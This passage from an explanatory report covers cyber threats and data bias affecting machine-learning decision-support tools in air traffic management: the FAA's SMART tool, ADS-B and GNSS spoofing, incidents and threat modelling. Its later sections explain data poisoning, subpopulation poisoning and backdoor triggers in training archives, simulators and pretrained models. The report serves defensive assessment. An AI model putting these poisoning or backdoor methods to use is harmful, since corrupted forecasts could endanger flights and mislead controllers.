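# Cybersecurity and data bias as threats to AI systems in air traffic management

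## Air traffic management and the AI tools that advise its staff

Air traffic management (ATM) is the group of services that keep aircraft apart and match the flow of flights to the capacity of airspace and airports. An air navigation service provider runs these services in a given airspace. In the United States, the provider is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also regulates aviation safety. Providers have used software to process radar data and flight plans for decades. More recently, they have begun to add tools that use machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them.

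Most of these tools provide decision support, which means they inform or advise a person who makes the decision. They can give bad advice like any software, but tampering and data bias deserve separate treatment. Tampering occurs when someone alters the data that a tool learned from or the data it receives in operation. Data bias can occur without an attacker, when the data that a tool learned from do not represent the conditions in which staff now use it.

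### Who separates aircraft and who manages the flow

An air traffic controller looks after a block of airspace, called a sector, or the runways and taxiways of one airport. The controller's first duty is to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which is called separation. Between airports, under radar, two aircraft must usually be either 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A predicted loss of separation is called a conflict. The controller resolves it by telling one or both pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed, normally some minutes before the aircraft would come too close.

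Traffic managers plan hours ahead and rarely speak to pilots. They compare the number of flights expected in a sector or at an airport with the number it can handle. Where demand is too high, they hold flights on the ground, space them out or reroute them. The FAA does this nationally from its Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. Staff there routinely deal with problems such as storms over Florida, fog in San Francisco and extra private flights to an event in Las Vegas, as Aratani reported in *At FAA command center, round-the-clock work to keep holiday flights on track*. The FAA handles roughly 16 million flights a year, according to the Volpe Center's *Enhancing Aviation Data Sharing* (2026).

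### The data that feed both jobs

Data collection starts before take-off, when the airline files a flight plan giving the route, altitude, speed and departure time. Weather services add data on winds, storms and visibility. Once the aircraft is airborne, primary radar detects it by the echo of a radio pulse, and secondary radar sends a query that the aircraft's transponder answers with a code and an altitude. Many aircraft also broadcast their identity, position and speed through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), usually more than once a second. The position comes from satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS). The broadcast is neither encrypted nor authenticated.

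Controllers give pilots most instructions by voice radio, and the pilot repeats each one (the readback) so that the controller can catch mistakes. On many routes, controllers can also send typed messages over a data link.

Software on the ground merges radar and ADS-B reports into one track for each aircraft, matches the track to a flight plan, and sends the result to the controller's screen and to traffic managers. According to the FAA's contract announcement *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the agency's next flow system will combine flight plans, airline schedules and real-time position updates to estimate present and future traffic. Because the data are shared, one false position can reach several tools at once, and two displays may agree only because they have the same source.

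### Five kinds of AI tool

The table lists each kind of tool's inputs, outputs, and users. The last column separates machine-learned tools from older software that does a similar job with rules or physical equations.

| Kind of tool | Input | Output | Main user | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-flow prediction | Schedules, flight plans, weather, airport capacity, staffing | Forecast of demand and congestion; suggested routes or departure times | Traffic managers, airline dispatchers | Learned tools in service |
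| Trajectory prediction | Track so far, flight plan, wind, aircraft type | Expected position and altitude minutes or hours ahead | Other software, and through it controllers | Older software in wide service; learned versions mostly in research or limited use |
| Conflict-resolution advice | Tracks and predicted paths of nearby aircraft | Suggested turn, altitude or speed | Controllers | Conflict warnings from older software in service; learned advice mainly in simulation |
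| Speech recognition | Radio audio | Transcript, or a warning that a readback is wrong | Controllers, trainers, analysts | Training and trials; little live use |
| Surveillance anomaly detection | ADS-B messages, radar tracks | Flag on a doubtful message or track | Technical staff, controllers | Simple cross-checks in service; learned detectors mainly in research |

The flow and conflict tools both build on trajectory prediction. Older software calculates an aircraft's climb from physics, but the climb depends strongly on the aircraft's weight, which the ground system often lacks. A learned model instead estimates the climb from thousands of earlier flights. If the estimate is wrong, a conflict tool may propose a manoeuvre to avoid a conflict that does not exist, or fail to warn of a real one.

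European providers and manufacturers are working on most of the same tools. At a November 2026 meeting in the research centre of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, companies showed systems that forecast delays and balance demand against capacity. Airbus Protect and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry demonstrated speech recognition that detects readback errors. *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) lists these as success stories and demonstrations but does not clearly separate products in daily use from prototypes, so a buyer should first ask which are which.

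### SMART, a flow tool in national use

The FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) is a tool that predicts air traffic flow. Its introduction in 2026 led to an unusually public argument about what such a tool must be shown to do. SMART is built by Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use a similar product from the company, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). In June 2026 the FAA gave the company a 12-year contract worth about $875 million for SMART and the Command Center's new flow system.

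Limited operations began on September 21, 2026 in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International. SMART brings together 200 data streams, among them weather patterns, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. From these it forecasts where aircraft will be, how much traffic the system can take and where congestion will form. It uses predictive machine learning, not the generative kind behind chatbots, as Davis notes in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

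The FAA's SMART tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* states that improving safety is not the aim. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the tool as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart. It also says the tool will find "potential conflicts before they occur". These appear to be mainly clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, rather than aircraft about to come too close to each other.

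A SMART forecast goes through several people before it affects a flight. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center. The Command Center passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* describes this process and the first results. By November 10, when the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route control centers, the tool had helped to reroute 180 flights. According to the FAA, this saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

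Those figures are weak evidence. They come to between three and four flights a day over 50 days, and a single autumn around one city offers few examples of the severe weather in which the tool should matter most. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) pointed out that the FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. The FAA also did not publish how often local facilities accepted the recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell whether experienced staff found the advice good.

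### The critics and the FAA's replies

On October 9 more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. In their letter, which the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, they said they had seen no safety evaluation and no sign that staff had received training. They asked which models SMART uses and how accurate it is in severe weather, with degraded data or during outages. They also raised automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked. WWNO reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART.

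Other Democrats, on the House transportation committee, asked Congress's audit office to investigate. They feared, among other things, that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", as quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. Hallucination usually means that a generative model has invented something, so the word fits a predictive tool badly. But a predictive tool can still give a precise forecast that is wrong, and that may look no different from a correct one.

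The government's main reply was that people make the decisions. Shepardson reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI", and that the department said the tool does not actively manage aircraft in flight. Officials also said they had tested SMART in phases and trained employees before expanding it, according to Davis. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Representative Don Beyer, an early critic, said a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some worries. Beyer still signed the October letter.

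Three days after the national expansion, on November 13, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Bedford later told Congress that the cause was a telecommunications fault. A contractor's technician was installing a router in Arkansas when the network became unstable and a flood of messages overloaded old copper lines, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). The outage still matters for securing such a tool, because a forecast that draws on 200 data streams depends on the networks that carry them. In a letter of November 24, House Democrats asked what backup exists if an outage affects SMART, as CNA reported in *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

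Bedford told a House hearing on December 1 that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. Bedford said the agency had expanded the tool because aviation companies and other users wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. The software runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centers, and a safety officer works within the project. Bedford named no benchmarks when asked which ones would show that the tool was ready to expand.

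Keeping SMART separate from controllers' systems is a good safeguard against an error directly sending two aircraft toward each other, but it does not address the problem of degraded data. Human review helps only if the reviewers can recognise a bad recommendation, and one based on a false or missing weather feed may look reasonable. The critics have shown that the FAA has published little evidence on this point, but not that SMART has caused harm.

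### How a learned model goes wrong

Training data are the examples from which a model learns its rules. For a model that predicts landing times at one airport, they might be three years of landings and hourly weather. Test data are examples that the developers hold back to measure the model's errors, such as a fourth year of landings. If some flights appear in both sets, the measured error will probably be too low, because the model was trained on those flights' landing times.

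Attackers can interfere with an AI model before or after it is trained. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. An insider might label false ADS-B tracks as normal in an archive, and an anomaly detector trained on the archive would later let similar tracks pass. An adversarial example is an input altered to cause a trained model to make an error. An attacker might adjust the positions of a fake aircraft by small amounts until a properly trained detector accepts it as real.

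Data bias is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions or people it serves. A speech recogniser trained only on recordings of American pilots is biased from its first day in a centre where most pilots speak English as a second language. Distribution shift occurs when operating conditions change and new data no longer resemble the training data. If a war closes a region's airspace, a flow model trained on the old routes may fail on the new ones, though it was accurate a week before. Staff may see the same rise in errors from data bias, distribution shift or an attack, so they cannot tell from the errors alone whether an attack has taken place.

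The word "bias" also commonly means the unequal treatment of people, which can occur with or without unrepresentative data. A landing-time model trained without winter weather data has biased data, but its errors need not fall on any particular group. If managers had habitually given small airlines the longest delays, a model trained on a complete and accurate record of their decisions could recommend the same unfair treatment. In speech recognition the two problems often occur together, since a shortage of recordings from some speakers can produce more errors for those speakers. Automation bias concerns how people use a tool, regardless of the data the tool learned from.

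### What a wrong output costs

A wrong flow forecast mostly wastes time and fuel. Bedford told the House hearing about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. Controllers could still separate the aircraft throughout. A forecast that is too low can indirectly reduce safety if more aircraft arrive in a sector than its controller can comfortably handle, but there is usually time to hold aircraft back or close the sector to new traffic.

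Wrong separation advice leaves much less time for correction. Two airliners flying toward each other at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute. If they are 40 miles apart at the same altitude, they will reach the 5-mile separation minimum in about two minutes and 20 seconds. In that time the controller must notice that the advice is wrong, choose another instruction, transmit it and hear the readback, and the pilots must begin to turn or climb. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground equipment, but it is a last resort after separation has failed.

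## Finding where an attacker could reach an AI tool

Threat modelling is a method for working out in advance who could interfere with a system, where and to what effect. For an AI tool in air traffic management, it takes five steps. The analyst lists the assets that matter, traces each data feed to its origin and marks who can alter the data along the way. The analyst then states what access and knowledge an attacker would have, and follows the false data forward until they reach a person with a decision to make. The last step helps the analyst judge how serious an attack would be. A forged position that shifts an hourly forecast from 31 arrivals to 32 may change nobody's decision, while one that misleads a conflict tool may leave a controller two minutes to notice the error.

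### Assets and data feeds

Most European aviation research projects list their assets with SecRAM, a security risk assessment method from SESAR, the European programme for modernising ATM. *Towards cybersecurity risk assessment for future ATM*, by Stelkens-Kobsch, Morlang and colleagues, explains that SecRAM divides assets into primary and supporting ones. A primary asset is something intangible that has value to the service, such as a process or a piece of information. A supporting asset is the hardware, software or person that stores, processes or transmits it. For a flow tool, the forecast of arrivals is a primary asset. Its supporting assets include the servers, network links, trained model file and the engineer who maintains them. An attacker has to go through a supporting asset to damage the forecast.

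SecRAM comes with spreadsheets of typical assets, threats and vulnerabilities. Stelkens-Kobsch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which many SESAR projects struggled to identify the relevant assets and threats using these lists. They add that the lists rarely change and cover mainly technical components. An analyst who relies on them could easily miss the assets specific to a machine-learning tool: the archive of past flights, its labels, the held-back test data and the code that cleans this data.

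To trace a feed, the analyst lists every stop between the sensor and the model. A wind forecast might go from a national weather service to a commercial supplier, then across the provider's network and through a program that fills gaps before reaching the model. At each stop, the analyst identifies who can write to the data, since read-only access does not allow someone to falsify them. Tracing also reveals tools and displays that agree only because they share a source.

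### What an attacker could do to a learned model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for describing an attacker's access and knowledge in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The report classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive AI separately from generative AI, and most of the tools that providers are adopting are predictive.

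During training, an attacker can poison the data or the model itself. Once the model is in service, an attacker can try evasion by feeding it adversarial examples, or query it to extract information. Attackers have three kinds of goal. An attack on availability prevents users from getting timely and reliable output, for example through inputs that take the model unusually long to process. An attack on integrity makes the model give the answer the attacker wants, such as a low forecast for one airport. An attack on privacy reveals something about the training data or the model, which in ATM might include flights an operator wished to keep confidential.

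NIST lists six capabilities. The examples in the last column are illustrations from air traffic management.

| Capability | What it means | How it might arise in ATM |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or changes training examples | An analyst's account can write to the flight archive |
| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Someone gains access to the supplier's model files |
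| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the model in service | A radio transmits forged ADS-B messages |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker can change examples but not their labels | The labels come from radar, which the attacker cannot reach |
| Source code control | The attacker changes the learning program or a library it uses | A developer installs a tampered open-source library |
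| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the outputs | An ordinary user's login |

Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model and its training data, to black-box, where they know little or nothing and can at most submit queries, with gray-box in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and say that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A buyer should therefore ask how much knowledge a supplier's security test assumed the attacker had. A buyer should also be careful about calling a model secret. If a supplier sells much the same model to airlines and to the air navigation service provider, someone with an airline login may be able to query a model very similar to the provider's.

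Some attacks need several capabilities. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a chosen pattern appears, and must later put that pattern into the live input. For a tool that accepts ADS-B, the second step is easier, because anyone with a suitable transmitter can send it input.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity and excludes errors that occur without an attacker. A threat model for an ATM tool needs to cover all three. It should also treat defences with some caution, because no mathematical proof of security exists for the widely used learning methods. Most defences therefore rely on experimental evidence and may fail against a new technique.

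### Forged broadcasts and false satellite positions

An attacker can forge ADS-B messages without breaking into any computer. Aircraft transmit them on 1090 MHz in a published format, and anyone within radio range of a receiver can do the same. The messages carry no authentication, so the receiver cannot verify the sender from the message alone.

*Cyber Threat Impact Analysis to Air Traffic Flows Through Dynamic Queue Networks* (Tamimi, Hahn and Roy, 2018) describes three forms of attack. In ghost injection, the attacker broadcasts positions for an aircraft that does not exist. In flood denial, the attacker jams the frequency, so real aircraft may vanish from the controller's screen. In trajectory modification, the attacker jams one aircraft's messages and replaces them with altered ones, so the aircraft appears somewhere else.

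To estimate the effect on traffic, Tamimi and colleagues modelled each route out of a sector as a queue. The number of aircraft waiting at the end of an interval is

x(t) = max(0, x(t − 1) + U(t) − C)

where U(t) is the number that join the queue in that interval and C is the number that the sector can pass on. Suppose that a route can take six aircraft per interval and five arrive. No queue forms. If ghosts lead the controller to close the route for four intervals, C falls to zero and 20 aircraft are waiting when it reopens. The queue then shrinks by only one aircraft per interval, so unless someone reroutes flights, a closure of four intervals takes another 20 to clear.

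In the simulations, ghosts that closed routes did the most damage to overall traffic. Jamming a sector controller's voice channel mostly affected that sector, and altered tracks mostly affected the aircraft concerned. These results depend on the assumption that controllers cannot tell ghosts from real aircraft and will shut the route. The assumption is most plausible where ADS-B is the only form of surveillance. Under radar cover, a ghost produces no echo and no transponder reply, and it usually matches no flight plan.

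GNSS spoofing acts earlier, on the satellite signals an aircraft uses to find its position. The aircraft's receiver calculates that position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak by the time they reach the aircraft, so a much closer transmitter can overpower them with imitations whose timing corresponds to a different place. The receiver then calculates the wrong position, and the aircraft's ADS-B equipment broadcasts it. The broadcast is a correctly formed message from a real aircraft, and the crew may not know that anything is wrong.

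This difference affects the choice of safeguard. A digital signature on ADS-B messages would expose a ghost, because the forger could not sign as a genuine aircraft. It would not expose GNSS spoofing, because a genuine aircraft would sign its own false position. Independent radar measurements help in both cases but are unavailable over oceans and other remote areas. Spoofing can also affect many aircraft in the same region, so similar shifts in the positions reported by neighbouring aircraft do not confirm that a position is right.

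GNSS spoofing also happens in practice. *Cyber in aviation* (Mana, 2025) reports that airliners experienced as many as 1,500 cases a day in the period up to August 2024, mainly in and around conflict zones. Mana manages EATM-CERT, EUROCONTROL's cyber emergency response team.

### Networks, suppliers, updates and insiders

Most other entry points are on the ground. An attacker on the network may be able to disrupt an AI tool by delaying or dropping data, without changing any. A model that last received a storm's position 40 minutes ago may still produce a forecast, so the traffic manager needs to know that the forecast is based on old data.

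An attack on a supplier can disrupt its customers through no fault of their own. In 2025, an attack on Collins Aerospace's MUSE, a system that airlines use to check in and board passengers, affected several major European airports. Staff had to process passengers by hand, which led to long queues, delays and cancellations, according to the European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026). The attack was not on air traffic management, but even a flow predictor with sound data feeds would probably have predicted poorly, because flights were not leaving on schedule.

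Updates are a form of supplier access in which the customer has agreed in advance to let the supplier replace the software. An update to a machine-learning tool may be a new model file with no readable change in the code. The European Commission and EU member states found that access during installation or maintenance, including remote access, was among the top risks for security-screening equipment at airports and borders. That finding does not apply directly to ATM, but remote maintenance of a flow tool raises the same question of who can log in and what they can change. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) earlier listed unpatched software, insecure supply chains and malicious uploads as possible weaknesses in the electronics on board airliners.

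An insider already has access. EATM-CERT attributed fewer than 1% of the aviation cyber events of 2023 to insiders, but it could not identify the actor in 38% of events, so the true share may be higher. An accident in January 2023 suggests what one insider could do. The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop* reported that contractors deleted files by mistake while synchronising the live and backup databases of the US system that warns pilots of hazards. The FAA stopped departures nationwide. An unnamed source in NBC Philadelphia's *Flight Disruptions Ease After FAA Outage, as Officials Vow to Investigate* said that the main and backup systems had received the same corrupted file. A malicious contractor would have needed no additional access, and a backup that copies every change immediately would have copied the sabotage too.

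### What US auditors found in 2026

Two reviews published in 2026 give reason to doubt that the systems supplying data to an American AI tool are well protected. In September, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) examined threats to the radio signals that aviation uses for communication, navigation and surveillance. It found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not completed the risk and mitigation assessments needed to deal with them, or updated the related security documents. The FAA also had no defined capability to monitor and detect all such threats in real time, so an AI tool may receive false positions before its user is warned about them.

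GAO also found weaknesses in the applications that pilots, airlines and the FAA use to exchange text messages. Because authentication and encryption are limited, an attacker could intercept messages or imitate them, for instance by falsely canceling a clearance. The FAA fully followed two of eight leading practices for working with other agencies and partly followed the other six. GAO made nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation, replying for the FAA, agreed with all of them. In a separate report, GAO found that the FAA had not fully carried out its cybersecurity strategy.

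The Transportation Department's inspector general audited the FAA's 45 high-impact computer systems between October 2024 and January 2026. According to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds* (2026), the auditors found that the agency had not put in place all the required baseline controls. In some cases it followed outdated standards, lacked documentation or failed to track and fix vulnerabilities. The inspector general warned that attacks on these systems could have severe or catastrophic effects on the national airspace.

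The FAA blamed limited funding, technical constraints and the complexity of its operations, and said many existing systems would need major modification or replacement. But it accepted the inspector general's four recommendations and said it planned to implement them fully by December 31, 2026. One of them is to put the latest security standards into effect, and that deadline is hard to reconcile with a need to replace equipment. Anyone assessing an AI tool in 2027 should ask for evidence that the work is complete on each system that supplies the tool with data.

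Neither review found that an attacker had used these weaknesses to mislead an AI tool. The weaknesses are in the older systems around such a tool, so its developers should not assume that someone upstream has already checked the data.

### Recorded incidents

EATM-CERT collects reports of cyber events from aviation organisations around the world. According to Mana, it counted 2,700 events in 2022, 6,320 in 2023 and 8,630 in 2024. The European Commission gives about 9,200 for 2025. More organisations report each year, and EATM-CERT's *2024 Report on Cyber in Aviation* (2024) credits the jump in 2023 to wider reporting, so the rise in reported events does not mean that attacks more than tripled.

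Air navigation service providers accounted for 16% of the 2023 events, or roughly 1,000. Across aviation, fraudulent websites made up 32% of events and phishing 23%, and most identified attackers were criminals, typically seeking money. Attackers therefore reach aviation organisations often, but EATM-CERT reported no effect on flight safety in 2023. For 2024, Mana said the team knew of no cyber incident that had compromised flight safety except interference with satellite navigation, which comes by radio and affects the positions that many ATM tools depend on.

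The best-known recent attack on a provider hit Deutsche Flugsicherung (DFS), Germany's state-owned air traffic control company, in August 2024. According to heise online's *Cyber attack on German air traffic control*, the intruders got into its administrative network, which DFS described as its office communications. Air traffic control continued normally. The Record's *German air traffic control agency confirms cyberattack, says operations unaffected* reported that DFS was still investigating whether the intruders had reached any data. In December 2025 the German government attributed the attack to the hacker group Fancy Bear and to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Russia called the accusation baseless, according to Connor's (2025) *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks*.

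DFS's separation of office and operational systems seems to have worked. A machine-learning tool can weaken that separation, because developers often prepare training data and test models on office or research computers before moving the models into operations. There is no public evidence that the intruders touched any such data. A threat model should still show where the training data is stored as well as where the finished tool runs.

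Two months later, a technical fault at DFS disrupted flights by affecting flight plans and weather data, both of which an arrival predictor would use. The operator of Frankfurt Airport said that about 70 flights were cancelled, according to ABC News' *Technical problem at German air traffic control causes delays and some cancellations*. The fault thus did more visible harm to operations than the earlier attack on DFS, which Germany blames on a foreign intelligence service.

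### When a fault looks like an attack

The US ground stop of November 13, 2026 shows how hard it can be at first to tell an attack from a malfunction. The FAA's network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to the agency's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Radar feeds and aircraft communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 en-route centers. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. A deliberate flood of connection requests is a standard way to disable a network, and controllers losing radar data would have seen much the same thing whether or not the flood was deliberate.

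*Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that officials said the same evening that they had no indication of a cyberattack or of a link to a Microsoft outage earlier that week. They did not yet know what had happened. The most useful clues were where the traffic came from and what had recently changed there. Engineers found excess traffic at the Arkansas radio site where the contractor, L3Harris, was installing the router, and at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that equipment at the Texas site had been replaced about three weeks earlier. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

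The cause was still in dispute weeks later. Bedford told Congress that the L3Harris technician had forced the installation through without knowing that the main fibre line was faulty, as quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Transportation Secretary Duffy complained that L3Harris had not handed over network logs. The company replied that FAA officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since November 14, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). When a provider buys an AI tool or the network behind it, the contract should specify who keeps the logs and how quickly the provider can get them.

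Whether the cause is a fault or an attack, the person running the tool should first stop trusting the affected feed and switch to another method. Engineers can recover from a fault by repairing the equipment and restarting, but after an attack they must also find out whether the intruder still has access and whether the data recorded that day are fit for later training. The FAA said that SMART had nothing to do with the outage, but its statement doesn't settle how good SMART's forecasts were while so much radar data was unreliable.

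### Worked example: an arrival-demand predictor

Suppose a provider buys a machine-learning tool to forecast how many aircraft will be due to land at one airport in each of the next six hours. The tool uses flight plans, airline schedules, aircraft positions and weather. A traffic manager uses the forecast to decide whether to hold flights on the ground at other airports.

The last column of the table compares the tool with a conventional program that counts flight plans and calculates arrival times from distance, speed and wind. If the same attack would mislead that program just as much, the risk comes from the feed or the network; otherwise, AI has added it. The safeguards are typical, and an assessor would have to confirm that each exists and works.

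| Entry point | Access required | Effect on the forecast | Existing safeguard | Would conventional software fail too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B reception | Transmitter within range of ground receivers | Ghost arrivals, or real ones missing | Comparison with radar and flight plans | Yes |
| Aircraft's GNSS receiver | Transmitter strong enough to reach the aircraft | Real flights appear too near or too far away | Comparison with radar, where available | Yes |
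| Flight plans and schedules | Login at an airline or a message supplier | False, missing or mistimed flights | Format checks, confirmation by the airline | Yes |
| Weather feed | Access to the supplier or its connection | Wrong arrival times, wrong effect of storms | Second source, staff forecasters | Yes, but the size of the error may differ |
| Network | Ability to flood or cut a link | Missing or old data | Backup links, time stamps | Yes, but a learned tool may fill the gap with a plausible guess |
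| Software or model update | Access to the supplier's systems | Any error the attacker chooses | Signed files, tests before installation | Yes, but a changed model is harder to inspect than changed code |
| Training archive | Permission to write to stored data | Errors in conditions the attacker chooses | Access controls, protected copies | No, unless staff tune the program on the same archive |
| Repeated queries, then altered inputs | User login, plus control of one live feed | Small input changes produce a large error | Login records, limits on queries | Mostly no |

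Following two of these rows through to the traffic manager shows why the last column matters. Suppose the airport can land 40 aircraft an hour and 38 are due. An attacker files six false flight plans, the forecast rises to 44, and the manager needlessly holds four real flights on the ground. The counting program would have made the same mistake. The remedy is for whoever runs the flight-plan system to verify plans before any software uses them, and every other tool that takes the feed would also benefit.

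Now suppose the attacker has altered the archive so that the model underestimates arrivals on foggy mornings. Fog limits the airport to 30 landings in an hour when 38 aircraft are due, but the model forecasts only 29, so the manager holds no aircraft back. Eight more aircraft arrive than the runway can take, and controllers must put them in holding patterns or slow the traffic behind them. They can still keep the aircraft apart, but their workload rises just when visibility is poor. Comparing positions with radar would not help, because every live input is correct.

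Keeping the counting program as a fallback would protect the provider in the second case, since its forecast of 38 would differ from the model's 29. It would not help with the false flight plans, because both programs would forecast 44.

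## Protecting training data from deliberate tampering

Checks on live data cannot expose an altered archive, as in the example of the foggy mornings, so the provider has to find the tampering in the archive or in the finished model. Tampering is hard to find in either place when the archive holds millions of flights and the attacker has changed a few dozen.

### How tampering changes a trained model

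A training record has inputs, such as the hour, runway and visibility, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. For a delay predictor, the label is the flight's actual delay. An attacker who alters the inputs changes which conditions the model associates with an outcome. If someone changes the recorded visibility on 100 foggy mornings to "clear", the model learns to expect longer delays in clear weather and has fewer examples of fog.

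Falsifying labels is a simpler way to tamper with training data and requires no knowledge of the model. According to NIST (2025), an attacker may have to falsify a large share of the labels to degrade a model's overall performance, and ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal such damage. Tampering that targets one kind of flight requires changing far fewer records and hardly affects overall accuracy.

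An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger, a pattern almost never found in genuine data, to some training records and giving them all the same false label. The model comes to rely on the trigger because it predicts that label so well. Gu and colleagues described the first such attack, on image classifiers, in *BadNets* (2017). *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a simple version, which puts a white square three pixels wide in the corner of 5, 10 or 20% of the training images and relabels them all as one class. The experimenters then tested each model on clean images and on images with the square. A provider does not know the trigger, so it can run only the first test, which a model with a backdoor may pass.

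In a flight archive, the trigger might be a rare aircraft type combined with an unusual requested altitude. The attacker would mark every such flight as on time, then later file flight plans with the same combination.

### Twenty false delay records

Suppose a tool predicts a flight's delay by averaging the delays of past flights in the same conditions. An attacker adds k false records, each showing a delay of f minutes, to n genuine records with an average of m. The average then moves by

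(f − m) × k / (n + k)

Adding 20 false records of 60-minute delays to 1,000 genuine records averaging 10 minutes raises the average by 50 × 20 / 1,020, or about one minute. The false records make up about 2% of that category. In a category with only 40 genuine records and the same average, they would make up a third of the total and raise the average by 50 × 20 / 60, or about 17 minutes. The table assumes that the genuine delays are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes.

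| Genuine records | False records | Mean before | Mean after | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 11.0 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 26.7 | 10 | 15 |

The smaller category might be heavy snow with one runway closed. Staff rarely see these conditions, so they are also less likely to notice that a 27-minute forecast is too high. NIST calls an attack on one such group "subpopulation poisoning" and notes that the number of false records needed is proportional to the group's size.

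The median, the middle value when the delays are in order, changes less than the mean. All twenty false records go to the top of the list, so the middle moves up by only ten places among the genuine delays. Raising the false delays to 600 minutes would lift the mean to about 207 minutes and leave the median at 15. This protection fails once false records outnumber genuine ones.

A median is also unaffected by how long the longest genuine delays were. In *Privacy-preserving federated machine learning in ATM*, Ruiz, Rungger and colleagues reported a mean error of 10.5 minutes and a median of 6.0 for the take-off times forecast by EUROCONTROL's existing system. A minority of very large errors accounts for the gap, and these are the most likely to disrupt a traffic plan.

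Real predictors are more complicated, but many contain averages of this kind. Decision-tree models, which Ruiz and colleagues used for some of their take-off forecasts, sort past flights into groups and combine values calculated from each group. A small group is vulnerable to tampering in much the same way as the 40 snow records.

### Ways into the training data

Developers of ADS-B tools often rely on shared archives. *VizADS-B* (2019) presents a detector of false messages and used the OpenSky archive because it found no other free source with enough data for one area. OpenSky collects messages from receivers that volunteers run. A volunteer could upload invented messages without transmitting anything, and a stranger could broadcast forged ones near an honest volunteer's receiver. If several suppliers train on the same archive, their products may all make the same error, so comparing them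 would not expose it.

Contractors may clean the records, label them or run the training itself. Organisations often outsource the training of large models because it is expensive. A contractor can also supply a simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor through the simulator alone, without controlling the rewards the model learns from. This matters for tools that give conflict-resolution advice, because developers train many of them on simulated traffic.

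Pretrained models have learned from data that the provider has never seen. For example, a developer might take a general speech recogniser and train it further on recordings of controllers. This may not remove a backdoor in the original model. NIST describes some backdoors that attackers designed to survive further training of a model's last layers on clean data. It also cites an audio trigger that listeners do not notice in live speech.

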